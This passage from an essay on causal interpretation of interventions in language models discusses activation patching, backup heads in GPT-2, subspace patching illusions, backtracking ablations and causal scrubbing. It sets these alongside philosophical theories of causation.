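which is true by the definition of interaction (in the manager example, 3 = 1 + 2). The paper calls the noising effect the natural indirect effect, one of the two conventions that mediation researchers use. What it adds is an account of when the interaction is large.

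In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and does not replace what was there before. Information can therefore always bypass a head, and later layers combine what the head wrote with what went around it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, for a smooth output measure,

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

Here δ_M is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and H̄ contains the average second derivatives of the output measure, which describe how sharply that measure curves. The interaction is zero if the head or its bypass does not change between prompts, or if the effects of the two changes just add downstream. A language model's later layers are curved almost everywhere, so a researcher can make the interaction small but can't assume it is zero.

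Noising and denoising rank heads more similarly when the two prompts are nearly alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by each method. On subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, the rank correlation was 0.996. On the indirect object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. The correlation was lower in some larger models. With three unrelated names, it fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, and on a task that involves comparing years, it was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. The similarity of the prompts also explains why Vig and colleagues saw so little interaction between attention heads, since their edit changed "she" to "he".

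Researchers often check their methods on small transformers compiled from a known program, but these models are poorly suited to revealing the problem. In 99 of the 129 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined, the interaction was effectively zero for every component and pair of inputs.

A head can rank very differently by denoising and by noising. The name mover L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of any head, 2.575, but its interaction of −2.281 leaves a noising effect of 0.294, which ranks twelfth. L9H6 ranks second by denoising and 142nd by noising, where its effect is negative, meaning that corrupting it improves the answer. Heads that detect the repeated name have the opposite pattern. L5H5 has a noising effect of 1.082 but a denoising effect of 0.020, because the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name and the rest of the network is not in a state to use the signal.

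Both rankings are correct, because each result supports a true counterfactual about a different run. Noising measures the effect of the head's output when everything else is working, and denoising measures its effect when everything else is corrupted. A researcher who writes that a head "has an effect of 0.294 on the task" has not said which run she means, and for L9H9 the other run gives a figure almost nine times as large.

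The problem grows when researchers remove several heads together. The joint effect is the sum of the individual noising effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more heads, and 26 heads have about 67 million such subsets. On the indirect object task, replacing the activations of the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and the drop was smaller with all 144 replaced on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Whether the 118 heads outside the circuit help with the task therefore depends on the state of the 26 inside it. They help while the circuit is intact, since replacing them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit's heads have been replaced, they push the output toward the wrong name, and replacing them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

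### Do the backup heads back anything up?

The cross-interaction of two heads also gives a direct test of backup. It is the amount by which one head's noising effect changes once the other is gone, so a positive value means that the head matters more in the other's absence. (The sign convention is the reverse of the one for ordinary interaction. H1 and H2 in the OR network have a cross-interaction of +1, and in the AND network −1.)

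Wang and colleagues described four of the eight backups as similar to name movers, and all four have negative interactions, as expected of redundant heads. But for three of them, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, the cross-interaction with the group of name movers is at most 0.02 in size, so they contribute about the same amount whether or not the name movers are working. Heads that resemble name movers less show the clearest signs of backup. When the name movers are gone, L10H2's effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 goes from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

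For L9H0, this is unsurprising given the network's layout. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and read only from earlier layers, so no head in layer 9 can change its output when L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 is removed. The same is true of L9H7, another of the eight. The direct effects of L9H0 and L9H7 could still have grown through the final rescaling, or they may have been there all along and ranked high only once the name movers were removed.

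The two studies are not quite comparable, because Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages and measured direct effects, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activations from individual prompts and measured total effects. Still, the later result gives reason not to infer from a negative interaction that a head substitutes for a particular other head. The interaction describes the head's relation to the rest of the network as a whole, and only a joint test can show which other heads are involved.

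Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and suspected that redundant components usually each add something measurable. A result from the task about years fits this suspicion. Ablating one early layer of GPT-2 small reduces performance by 0.374 and ablating the next reduces it by 0.517, but ablating both reduces it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The two layers partly overlap in function, but the effect of each is easy to detect by itself.

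### How each account handles redundancy

Simple counterfactual dependence fails in both the OR network and the network with a reserve. On the clean run, the output would have been 1 whatever H1 had done, even though H1 helped produce it. The available repairs do not all solve the same cases.

Lewis's chains solve preemption only if some event occurs after the reserve cause has stayed inactive but before the effect. In a language model, a name mover's output is still in the residual stream after the last backup has run. If a researcher subtracts it there, the backups can no longer respond, and the correct name loses the name mover's support. The final answer therefore depends on the output at that point, which in turn depends on the head. Chains do not help with the OR network, where H2 is already active at every stage. Lewis set symmetrical cases like this aside in 1973 because he had no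 firm opinion about them.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual cause, published in 2005, covers both. Roughly, X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if both hold and one can set some of the other variables to values at which

- changing X changes Y, and
- with X left at x, Y keeps its actual value y, even if one returns any of the other variables to their actual values.

A cause must also include nothing superfluous. In the network with a reserve, holding R at its actual value of 0 makes the output depend on H1. In the OR network, setting H2 to 0 has the same effect. Halpern's 2015 revision allows variables to be held fixed only at their actual values, so in the OR network H1 and H2 together are a cause, and each is only part of it.

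Measuring a head's direct effect applies this definition, because it changes the head while holding all other heads at their actual values. Wang and colleagues found the name movers this way before they knew that any backups existed. Holding the other heads fixed would be wrong for a head like L5H5, which works through them and would appear to do nothing.

Cartwright's probabilistic theory requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every background context. Skyrms's weaker condition requires it to do so in at least one context and to lower the probability in none. When H2 is 0, H1 raises the probability of output 1 from 0 to 1, but when H2 is 1, H1 makes no difference. H1 therefore fails Cartwright's condition and passes Skyrms's. The combination of H1 at 1 and H2 at 0 never occurs in ordinary runs, so someone has to intervene to create it.

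Preemption is harder for these theories if the claim is about a particular run. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy hits the bottle with half her throws and Billy with 90 per cent of his. Billy intends to throw only if Suzy doesn't, and keeps to this plan nine times out of ten. Suzy's throw lowers the probability that the bottle breaks from 81 to 54.5 per cent, yet when her rock hits, her throw causes the bottle to break. Cartwright's contexts can't correct this, because they leave out anything the cause influences, and Suzy's throw influences whether Billy throws.

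Luke Fenton-Glynn's 2017 account adapts Halpern and Pearl's idea to probabilities. Billy did not in fact throw. If one intervenes to keep him from throwing, Suzy's throw raises the probability of breakage from 1 to 50 per cent (the 1 per cent allows for other accidents). The account assumes that every combination of values has a positive probability, which is never true of a deterministic network. It uses this assumption to recover the causal graph from the probabilities, but someone who already has the network's equations can compute the effect of each intervention without it.

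A follower of Dawid can compare average outputs over the two inputs. In the OR network, setting H1 to 1 always gives output 1, and setting it to 0 gives output 1 half the time. The comparison detects an effect of H1 that the clean run alone would miss, because the averages include the corrupted input, where H2 is not active. In the XOR network, by contrast, averaging over inputs hid the effect of H1.

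The table collects the verdicts. The first four rows concern the clean run, and the others concern the unit in general.

| Test | H1 in the OR network | H1 with a reserve | The reserve R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output depends on the unit | No | No | No |
| Lewis's chains | No | Yes | No |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Halpern, 2015 | Only as part of a cause | Yes | No |
| Raises the probability in every context (Cartwright) | No | No | No |
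| Raises it in some context, lowers it in none (Skyrms) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Setting the unit changes the average output | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "No" for R in the first four rows is correct, because the reserve did nothing on the clean run, just as Billy did nothing when Suzy threw. A test that finds no effect of a dormant backup therefore misses no cause of that output, but it does miss information that a researcher needs for other purposes, such as predicting what the model will do after an edit.

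The repairs also differ in how many experiments they require. Lewis's chains and the direct effect each need one well-chosen experiment per head, and comparing averages needs only runs in both directions. Halpern and Pearl's definition generally requires a search over sets of components, because it doesn't specify which ones to hold fixed. The contexts of Cartwright and Skyrms require such a search too. With 143 other heads, each either intact or corrupted, there are 2¹⁴³ contexts for a single head. Detecting a reserve that is inactive on both prompts also requires either a joint removal or a lucky guess about what value to inject. Wang and colleagues avoided a blind search because they already knew which three heads shared a function and removed those together.

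### The boulder and the hiker

Mueller's other difficulty is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive, which matters when causes act through intermediate steps. He uses the standard example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, since without it the hiker would have walked on, and the hiker's survival depends on the ducking. But the survival does not depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have been safe anyway.

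Lewis's definition makes causation transitive even though dependence is not, so it counts the boulder as a cause of the hiker's survival. This odd result comes from the same chains of dependence that let the definition count the name movers as causes. In a language model, altering any head nearly always changes the residual stream at least slightly, and the output depends on the residual stream. Through such chains, the definition would count nearly every head as a cause of every output.

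Halpern gives conditions under which dependence carries along a chain from A through B to C. In Mueller's version, A must have two values that lead to two different values of B. The first value of B must lead to one outcome, and the second values of A and B together must lead to a different outcome. The hiker example fails the last condition because the hiker survives both when there is a boulder and the hiker ducks, and when there is no boulder and the hiker doesn't duck.

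These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, although Mueller calls them both. Suppose B copies A, and C = A + B. Changing A from 0 to 1 changes C from 0 to 2, so C depends on A. Yet setting B to 1 does not determine C, because C also depends directly on A.

Dependence also carries along the chain from A to C if A can bring about every value of B and B lies on every path from A to C. Mueller thinks that single neurons and heads will rarely satisfy either set of conditions, because so many other routes run alongside them. He suggests that the whole residual stream could be a suitable intermediate step, since everything passes through it. The residual stream does lie on every path, but no single head can bring about every value of it. A head might change it only in a direction that later layers do not use, and then the output would not depend on the head.

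Mueller illustrates the problem this causes in practice with Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Marks and colleagues had earlier mapped the sparse autoencoder features that lead the model to continue a numbered list with "4" after "3". One of them, a succession feature in layer 3, promotes the next item in a sequence, but it had no inputs in the published circuit. Mueller reran the method, targeting this feature's activation instead of the final logits, and found features for particular numbers in layer 0, for lists of numbers in layer 1 and for increasing sequences in layer 2. Mueller also found a parallel chain that led from features for commas to features for commas within lists of numbers.

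This case is less clear-cut than the hiker. The earlier features may well have affected the final logits too weakly to pass the threshold, in which case dependence did carry along the chain but became weak. Either way, a method that keeps only components with a noticeable effect on the output will omit the steps that explain how those components arise. A drawback of keeping every local dependence is that the new map also included features that respond to numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the texts in the sample more than how the model counts. Mueller recommends keeping some local dependences, using more varied prompts, and checking the result on held-out data that differs in controlled ways. He would also read each arrow in a circuit as a claim only about the two components it connects.

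Probabilistic theories have the same difficulty. Suppose a boulder rolls on half of all walks, and hikers duck 90 per cent of the time when there is a boulder and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. With a boulder, ducking raises the chance of survival from 10 to 90 per cent. Without one, ducking raises it from 98 to 100 per cent, since there are always a few loose stones. The boulder makes ducking more likely, and ducking makes survival more likely in both contexts (and overall, from 89 to 91 per cent). But the boulder lowers the chance of survival from 98 to 82 per cent, so even Cartwright's strict condition can hold at each step without holding between the boulder and survival.

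Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober examined this question in 1983 and proved a sufficient condition for probabilistic causes to be transitive. The simplest case is a chain in which the middle step, whether present or absent, screens the first off from the last. Then

P(C | A) − P(C | not-A) = [P(B | A) − P(B | not-A)] × [P(C | B) − P(C | not-B)],

and if both factors on the right are positive, so is the result. The hiker's ducking does not screen off the boulder, because a boulder is dangerous whether one ducks or not. For the same reason, a head in a language model will seldom satisfy the condition, since the residual stream carries information around it. A researcher who gave up counterfactuals for probability-raising in order to escape Mueller's second problem would find it waiting for her.

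### Why Mueller keeps the counterfactual theory

Mueller considers two reasons why these problems might not matter enough to change theories or methods. The first is that missing a few components may be acceptable when there are so many to search. He replies that some kinds of behaviour may be encoded more redundantly than others, so the omissions could be biased towards those kinds. The second is that the problems arise only if causation is all or nothing, whereas effects in a network come in degrees. He replies that A can have almost no effect on the output even if A strongly affects B and B strongly affects the output, and that redundant components will still have misleadingly small effects.

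He still finds the alternatives worse. Regularity theories, which say that one thing causes another if the second regularly follows the first, would count mere correlations as causes. Inferential theories derive effects from causes by rules, and recent versions handle both overdetermination and non-transitivity, but he doubts that researchers could distinguish evidence for them from evidence of a strong correlation. Another theory treats causation as the transfer of a conserved quantity such as energy, but it is unclear what that quantity would be in a transformer. Theories based on shorter descriptions pick out variables that describe an effect well but may not produce it. Counterfactuals are easy to obtain in a network, so he thinks the remaining difficulty is scale. He proposes building toy models with known redundancy and using them to develop better search methods.

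That seems a good reason to keep intervening, but it does not favour counterfactuals over Dawid's position. A follower of Dawid would run the same experiments and describe removing the name movers and testing the backups as a joint intervention. The counterfactual theory is better suited to asking which heads produced the answer "Mary" on one particular run. Even there, simple dependence gives the wrong result when a backup takes over, and correcting this requires Lewis's chains or Halpern and Pearl's definition.

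## Subspace patching and activations the network never produces

Removing the name mover heads from GPT-2 small barely changed its answers, even though those heads had been producing them. Interventions can also lead to the opposite error, by showing that the output depends on something that plays no part in ordinary runs. The best-studied examples come from subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one direction.

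Researchers patch single directions because many features in language models seem to correspond to combinations of neurons and not to individual ones. Let v be a direction of length 1, a the activation in the current run, and a* the stored activation from another prompt. The patched activation is

a + (v·a* − v·a) v.

The dot product v·a measures how far a extends along v. The patch replaces this value with the one from the other prompt and leaves the part of a at right angles to v unchanged.

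### A direction made of two parts

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how such a patch can mislead. In their terms, an activation can have a disconnected part, which varies with the input but has no effect downstream, and a dormant part, which would affect the output but hardly ever varies. Patching either part alone does nothing, but patching along a mixture of the two can change the output.

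Their toy network has one input, x, and three hidden units. Units h1 and h3 copy x, and h2 is always 0. The output is 2 × h2 + h3, so it always equals x. The component under test consists of h1 and h2, and h3 bypasses it. If x is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, the component's activation (h1, h2) is (1, 0) for the singular and (−1, 0) for the plural.

Next, we patch from the plural run into the singular run along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The singular activation has a component of 0.71 along this direction, and the plural one has −0.71. Replacing 0.71 with −0.71 subtracts 1 from both coordinates of the singular activation, which gives (0, −1). The output becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, the same as the network gives for a plural subject.

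| Patch into the singular run | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h1 only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both units | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Along (1, 1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Along (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The network does produce the patched number, −0.71, but with h1 at −1 and h2 at 0. The patch reaches the same number by lowering both units, so the variation in h1 turns into a change in h2. The change in the dormant part is proportional to cos α × sin α, where α is the angle between the direction and the disconnected part. The effect is therefore largest at 45 degrees, where the direction mixes the two parts equally.

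In the last two rows, the two diagonals shift the output by −2 and +2, so one could also say that the component contains two directions that both carry x and always cancel.

### The MLP in layer 8

Each layer of GPT-2 small has attention heads and an MLP, a block of 3,072 neurons. A weight matrix maps the neurons' activations to 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream. The activations can therefore change along at least 2,304 independent directions, three quarters of the total, without affecting anything later in the network.

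Makelov and colleagues looked for a mixed direction in the layer 8 MLP, using the task in which the model has to complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". This MLP lies between the heads that signal the position of the repeated name and the name movers that use that signal. Wang and colleagues had found that the MLP did not contribute significantly to the task.

To find the direction, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen output. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, to make the model prefer the wrong name. For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream after layer 8. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched along what was left. Every direction in the residual stream can affect at least one later component, so there they defined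 the disconnected part as whatever the three name movers do not read.

| What they patched | Average loss of logit difference (%) | Wrong name predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

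A loss above 100 per cent means that the model tends to favour the wrong name. Patching along the MLP direction removed nearly half of the logit difference, but removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly improved the model's performance. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect without its disconnected part.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, trained a direction on the random MLP's activations, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction did, so the effect seems to depend on where the MLP sits in the network rather than on what it has learned. The researchers expect to find similar directions in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual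 stream.

### What the reply disputes and what it accepts

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, responded within a few months in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and argue that a genuine representation will usually have a disconnected part too, because inputs make activations vary in directions that later layers ignore. On this view, if removing that part eliminates the effect, that does not show the representation is illusory.

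Wu and colleagues give the example of h3, the unit that really carries x in the toy network. If all three hidden units count as one component, only the direction (0, 2, 1) affects the output. The direction of h3, (0, 0, 1), then splits into a relevant part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). They calculate that patching with the relevant part alone keeps only 20 per cent of the effect, so h3's direction would fail the test even though it is the one direction everybody accepts.

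This figure depends on using the relevant part at its reduced length. The test instead patches along the subspace that this part spans, which rescales the part to length 1 and keeps the whole effect. A footnote in the reply wrongly states that rescaling would make the loss larger. The objection still holds in another form, because the diagonal also passes the rescaled test. With a single output, the relevant part of any direction lies along (0, 2, 1), and patching along that always has the full effect. The test therefore cannot tell h3 from the diagonal unless h3 is outside the component. In GPT-2's MLP, up to 768 dimensions are relevant, so the test can tell directions apart there.

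Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's prediction only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a patch can roughly halve the logit difference without changing the prediction, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so three such effects together would change the answer.

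The reply is more persuasive about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL give the wrong answer to factual prompts, such as "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues say, such a direction may only return the other fact's answer. Makelov and colleagues avoided this problem in the names experiment by testing directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

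The two sides agree on much. Wu and colleagues accept that the effect will be common in MLPs, and they found in their own experiments that this MLP carries hardly any information about the position of the names. They don't discuss the random weights. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true mechanistic explanation and cannot rule out directions that really cancel. They also show that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the diagonal look like the direction that really carries x. In a language model, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, and they think heads and MLPs differ too much for that to be a natural description.

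### What the network uses and what could change it

In the toy network, the output on the singular input would have been −1 if the activation along the diagonal had taken its plural value and everything at right angles had stayed the same. A follower of Dawid gets a result that matches this counterfactual. Setting the activation along the diagonal to its plural value makes the output −1 on both inputs, and setting it to its singular value makes the output 1 on both.

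On the probabilistic account, h2 contributes nothing, because it is always 0 and the probability of an output given any other value is undefined. But the account gives the wrong result for the diagonal as a whole. The activation along the diagonal is 0.71 whenever the output is 1 and −0.71 whenever it is −1, so it raises the probability of output 1 from 0 to 1, just as the idle unit did in the copy network. Getting the right result requires separating h1 from h2 first, which requires knowing the weights.

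The network uses h3 to tell singular from plural, and since h2 is constant, there is good reason to leave it out of that answer. The counterfactual theory can give the same answer if we instead patch h1 and h2 together. This gives the component an activation that it really has on the other input, and the output stays at 1.

The diagonal is a correct answer to the question of what could change the network's behaviour. Makelov and colleagues connect this to ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to the weight matrix of one MLP. Earlier work had found that ROME can succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits with interventions on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the interventions stopped working. Editing can legitimately use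 a dormant pathway, because its purpose is to alter the model, but a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored in that layer.

### Zero, mean, resampled and optimised replacements

The patched activation in the toy network, (0, −1), does not occur on any input. Other replacement values can also lie outside the network's normal range, to different degrees. Suppose a component's activation is (11, 1) on every singular prompt and (9, 1) on every plural one, and we patch a run on a singular prompt.

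| Replacement | New activation | Distance from the nearest natural one |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 9.1 |
| Mean over both kinds of prompt | (10, 1) | 1.0 |
| Resampled from a plural prompt | (9, 1) | 0 |
| Patched from a plural prompt along (1, 1) | (10, 0) | 1.4 |

The ranking varies between components. Zero may be the most common value of a neuron that is inactive on most prompts, and the mean may fall in a gap between two clusters of activations. An optimised replacement, such as a patch along a direction found by DAS, has no fixed place in the ranking, because training optimises its effect on the output regardless of how unnatural the activation becomes.

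Resampling the whole activation has a distance of zero only if one looks at the component by itself. The rest of the network is still processing the singular prompt, and the combination may never occur naturally. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this point. If the natural activations fill a circle of radius r, then taking one coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the other from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 41 per cent farther from the centre than any natural activation. Swapping coordinates is certain to produce a natural activation only if every combination of the coordinates' values already occurs. The copy network violated much the same condition.

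Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in Llama-based language models, comparing natural activations with those produced by three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and patching with DAS. All three shifted the activations by more than the natural variation between samples. The sparse autoencoder did so even though the researchers had not changed any of its features.

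### When an unnatural activation misleads

An experiment can still be valid when a patch moves activations outside their natural distribution. Grant and colleagues call this departure harmless if later layers cannot respond to it, as when the next weight matrix multiplies the change by zero. It is also harmless if later layers respond only to the sign of a number and the patch changes only its size. Whether the departure matters depends on the claim, since a change that doesn't affect a layer's output could still undermine a claim about how individual weights inside the layer contribute.

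The harmful cases involve what they call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but active under the intervention. In their example, a small network assigns an input to class A if any of three units fires. Natural inputs in class A activate the first or second unit, and those in class B activate none, so the third unit never fires on natural inputs. The experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to two activations from class B, and the network assigns both to class A. In one case the first unit fires, as it does for some natural inputs, but in the other only the third does. Someone who looked only at the classifications would count both as successes, even though the second is not evidence about the natural mechanism.

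As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. The network then no longer assigns it to class A, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from the hidden pathway. But this check is too strict, because it also rejects the patch that worked through the first unit. The nearest mixture is the plain average of the two class A activations, and the network does not assign that average to class A.

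A patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. When the researchers add a third class and a number representing context, the second patched activation is classified as A, as intended, while the context is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, it is classified as C, although no natural activation in the example would be. Finding every such case would require testing every context, so the researchers recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far they depart from natural activations.

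Their remedy is to add a penalty to the training of DAS. If a patch is meant to make one variable plural and leave the others unchanged, the researcher averages natural activations that have those values and penalises the patch for its distance from this average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing the patches' accuracy. On artificial data with ten classes, a version of the penalty reduced the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions found with it also worked better on classes absent from training.

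Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller departure makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out, and that they have no general method for deciding which departures are harmful. The penalty also requires a hypothesis about the network's variables, because the researcher uses that hypothesis to select the natural activations.

### Small miracles and backtracking

Patching produces unnatural activations because it changes a component without changing what led to it. Lewis's rule of keeping the past fixed relies on the same kind of break between a state and its causes, which philosophers call a small miracle. A backtracking counterfactual instead changes the past so that the new state arises from it lawfully. For example, one might say that if the barometer had shown a higher reading, the air pressure would have been higher.

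The two give different answers in the verb agreement example. Patching the head gave a logit difference of +1 on "The manager". A backtracker would say that if the head had carried its plural value, the prompt would have been "The managers" and the logit difference would have been −3.

Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, develops a backtracking method for small networks. He argues that setting neurons to zero directly disrupts the coordinated pattern of activity that represents a feature, so his "coherent counterfactual ablations" change the input instead. The method repeatedly makes the smallest input change that lowers the chosen neurons' activations at equal rates, until they reach zero. He then tests which other neurons have changed and records the links in a directed simplicial complex, a kind of graph that can also connect groups of three or more neurons.

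The network can produce every state along the way from some input, though that input may not resemble its training data. Bleher presents the method as an application of Pearl's three steps for counterfactuals. But Pearl's procedure changes an equation and keeps the external variables fixed, whereas this method does the reverse.

He tested the method on networks that classify points by their quadrant. He built one of them by hand, with four neurons in the first layer that detect whether each coordinate is positive or negative, and later neurons that combine these signals into classes. The strongest links ran in both directions between a class neuron and the two detectors that feed it. Signals in this network only run forwards, so the class neuron cannot influence the detectors. The backward link appears because switching the class neuron off requires moving the point, which changes the detectors'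 activations. Only 40 per cent of the links between pairs of neurons in this network matched a direct connection. Networks with random weights gave complexes about as large as those of trained networks, so the size of a complex is not evidence of learned structure.

The method loses the direction of influence because it does not hold the other neurons fixed. In the copy network, switching off the idle unit H3 by changing the input from 1 to 0 also switches off H1 and the output. A backtracking test would therefore give the false result that the output depends on H3, as probability-raising did. Backtracking does better with the XOR network, where the smallest change that flips H1 flips only one input, which always changes the output.

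In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, backtracking gives the diagonal its plural value by changing x to −1. The dormant unit stays at 0, and no unnatural activation appears. But backtracking from either h1 or h3 also makes the output −1, so the test cannot identify which of them carries the signal. Patching can, because it changes one without changing the other. Backtracking cannot be used to test h2, because h2 is 0 for every input.

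The method would also be harder to apply to a language model, whose input tokens cannot change by small amounts. A researcher would have to find another prompt that gives the component the desired activation, and even a one-word edit changes the activations of many components at once.

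## Causal scrubbing: a screening-off claim tested by resampling

Patching tests one component or direction at a time, but an explanation of a behaviour usually involves several components, each carrying particular information. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test the whole explanation. The researcher states which feature of the input each component carries. She then replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever her hypothesis implies that this makes no difference, and checks whether the network still performs as well.

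### A scrubbed run, step by step

In an example adapted from the original post, a network reads three numbers and should answer yes if either of the first two is above 3. Units A, B and C read the numbers, and unit D combines their activations. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number is above 3, B represents whether the second is, D represents whether at least one of them is, and C and the third number do not matter.

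1. Pick a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is yes.
2. If D carries only a yes or a no, any other input with the same answer should do as well. Pick one at random, say (8, 0, 4).
3. Find activations for A, B and C. For A, pick a random input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) in having a first number above 3, say (4, 9, 1). For B, pick one that agrees in having a second number of 3 or less, say (1, 2, 6). For C, pick any input.
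4. Do the same for whatever feeds A and B. A still receives a first number of 4, but its second and third numbers come from an arbitrary input, because according to the hypothesis A ignores them.
5. Compute D and the answer from these activations, and record the loss, which measures how far the output is from the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

The experimenter repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the loss. If the hypothesis is right, the average should equal the network's ordinary loss. The score is

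recovered performance = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original),

where L_shuffled is the loss after randomly permuting the right answers. A score of 100 per cent means that scrubbing did no harm, and 0 means that the scrubbed network does no better than one whose outputs are unrelated to the answers.

Redwood Research prefers random replacements to zeros or averages because a component can count as not mattering even if later layers rely on its usual range of activations, as long as they don't use the differences between inputs. A random replacement keeps that range and removes only the connection with the current input.

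### Screening off, tested by intervention

The hypothesis about each component has the form that Reichenbach gave to screening off. If F is the feature that activation A is supposed to carry, and Y is the output, then once F is known, the rest of A should make no difference:

P(Y | F = f, A = a) = P(Y | F = f).

But checking this equation on recorded runs would give the wrong result. Suppose an attention head's activation encodes both the subject noun and its number, and later layers use only the number from it. The noun also affects the output by other routes, so the network assigns a higher probability to "is" after some singular nouns than after others. Among singular prompts, the head's activation would then help predict the output, and the equation would fail even though the hypothesis about the head is true.

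Causal scrubbing avoids this by setting the activation. For each input x, it draws another input x′ at random from those with F(x′) = F(x), and runs the network on x with the activation from x′. The noun the head now carries is unrelated to the noun in the prompt, so any remaining effect on the output must come from the head itself.

Recorded runs of the copy network do not show whether the output copies H1 or the idle unit H3, but causal scrubbing does. To test the hypothesis that H3 carries the input and H1 does not matter, the experimenter gives H1 a random value. The output is then wrong half the time, so the hypothesis fails. The reverse hypothesis passes because giving H3 a random value does not change the output.

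A follower of Dawid can accept all of this, since the result is an average over interventions. Someone who accepts counterfactuals can make the stronger claim that, on a given input, the output would have been the same if the activation had come from any other input that shares the feature. An unchanged average doesn't establish this claim. Establishing it would require comparing each scrubbed output with the original.

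### What the percentages mean

One of the first applications was to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers first claimed that three heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before one has opened. A second claim described how the first two heads get their information, and a third described how the remaining head does.

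The first and second claims together recovered 88 per cent of performance, the first and third 84 per cent, and all three 72 per cent. Testing the full hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. A more specific hypothesis allows more replacements, so its score tends to be lower even if each added claim is nearly right.

The reverse also holds, which complicates the second application, to induction heads in a two-layer model. These attention heads help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. A simple hypothesis about how they work recovered 35 per cent of performance, and after several edits it recovered 86 per cent. The edits may well have made the hypothesis more accurate, but they also allowed information to flow along more paths, which tends to raise the score anyway.

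One of the researchers later commented on the post that it had been a mistake to think they knew how to interpret these numbers. A score of 72 per cent might reflect one serious error or many small ones. In another comment, one of the authors wrote that the team stopped working on interpretability a few months after these results, partly because they showed how incomplete its explanations of real models were.

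A false hypothesis can also score well. Suppose a network has to guess the last digit, 0 or 1, of a scrambled version of a number, but cannot compute the scrambled version. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Declining to answer always scores 0. The network therefore guesses in easy rounds and declines in hard ones, averaging 0.25 points over both kinds.

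Now suppose someone claims that in hard rounds the network outputs the right answer. To scrub a hard round, the experimenter picks a random round in which the network's supposed output is the same. Half the time this is an easy round in which the network actually guessed that digit, so the scrubbed network earns 10 points. The overall average rises to about 2.6 because the experimenter used the right answer, which the network did not have, to choose the replacement. A tenfold improvement would show that this hypothesis is wrong, but a smaller gain from leaked answers could offset a real loss elsewhere and go unnoticed.

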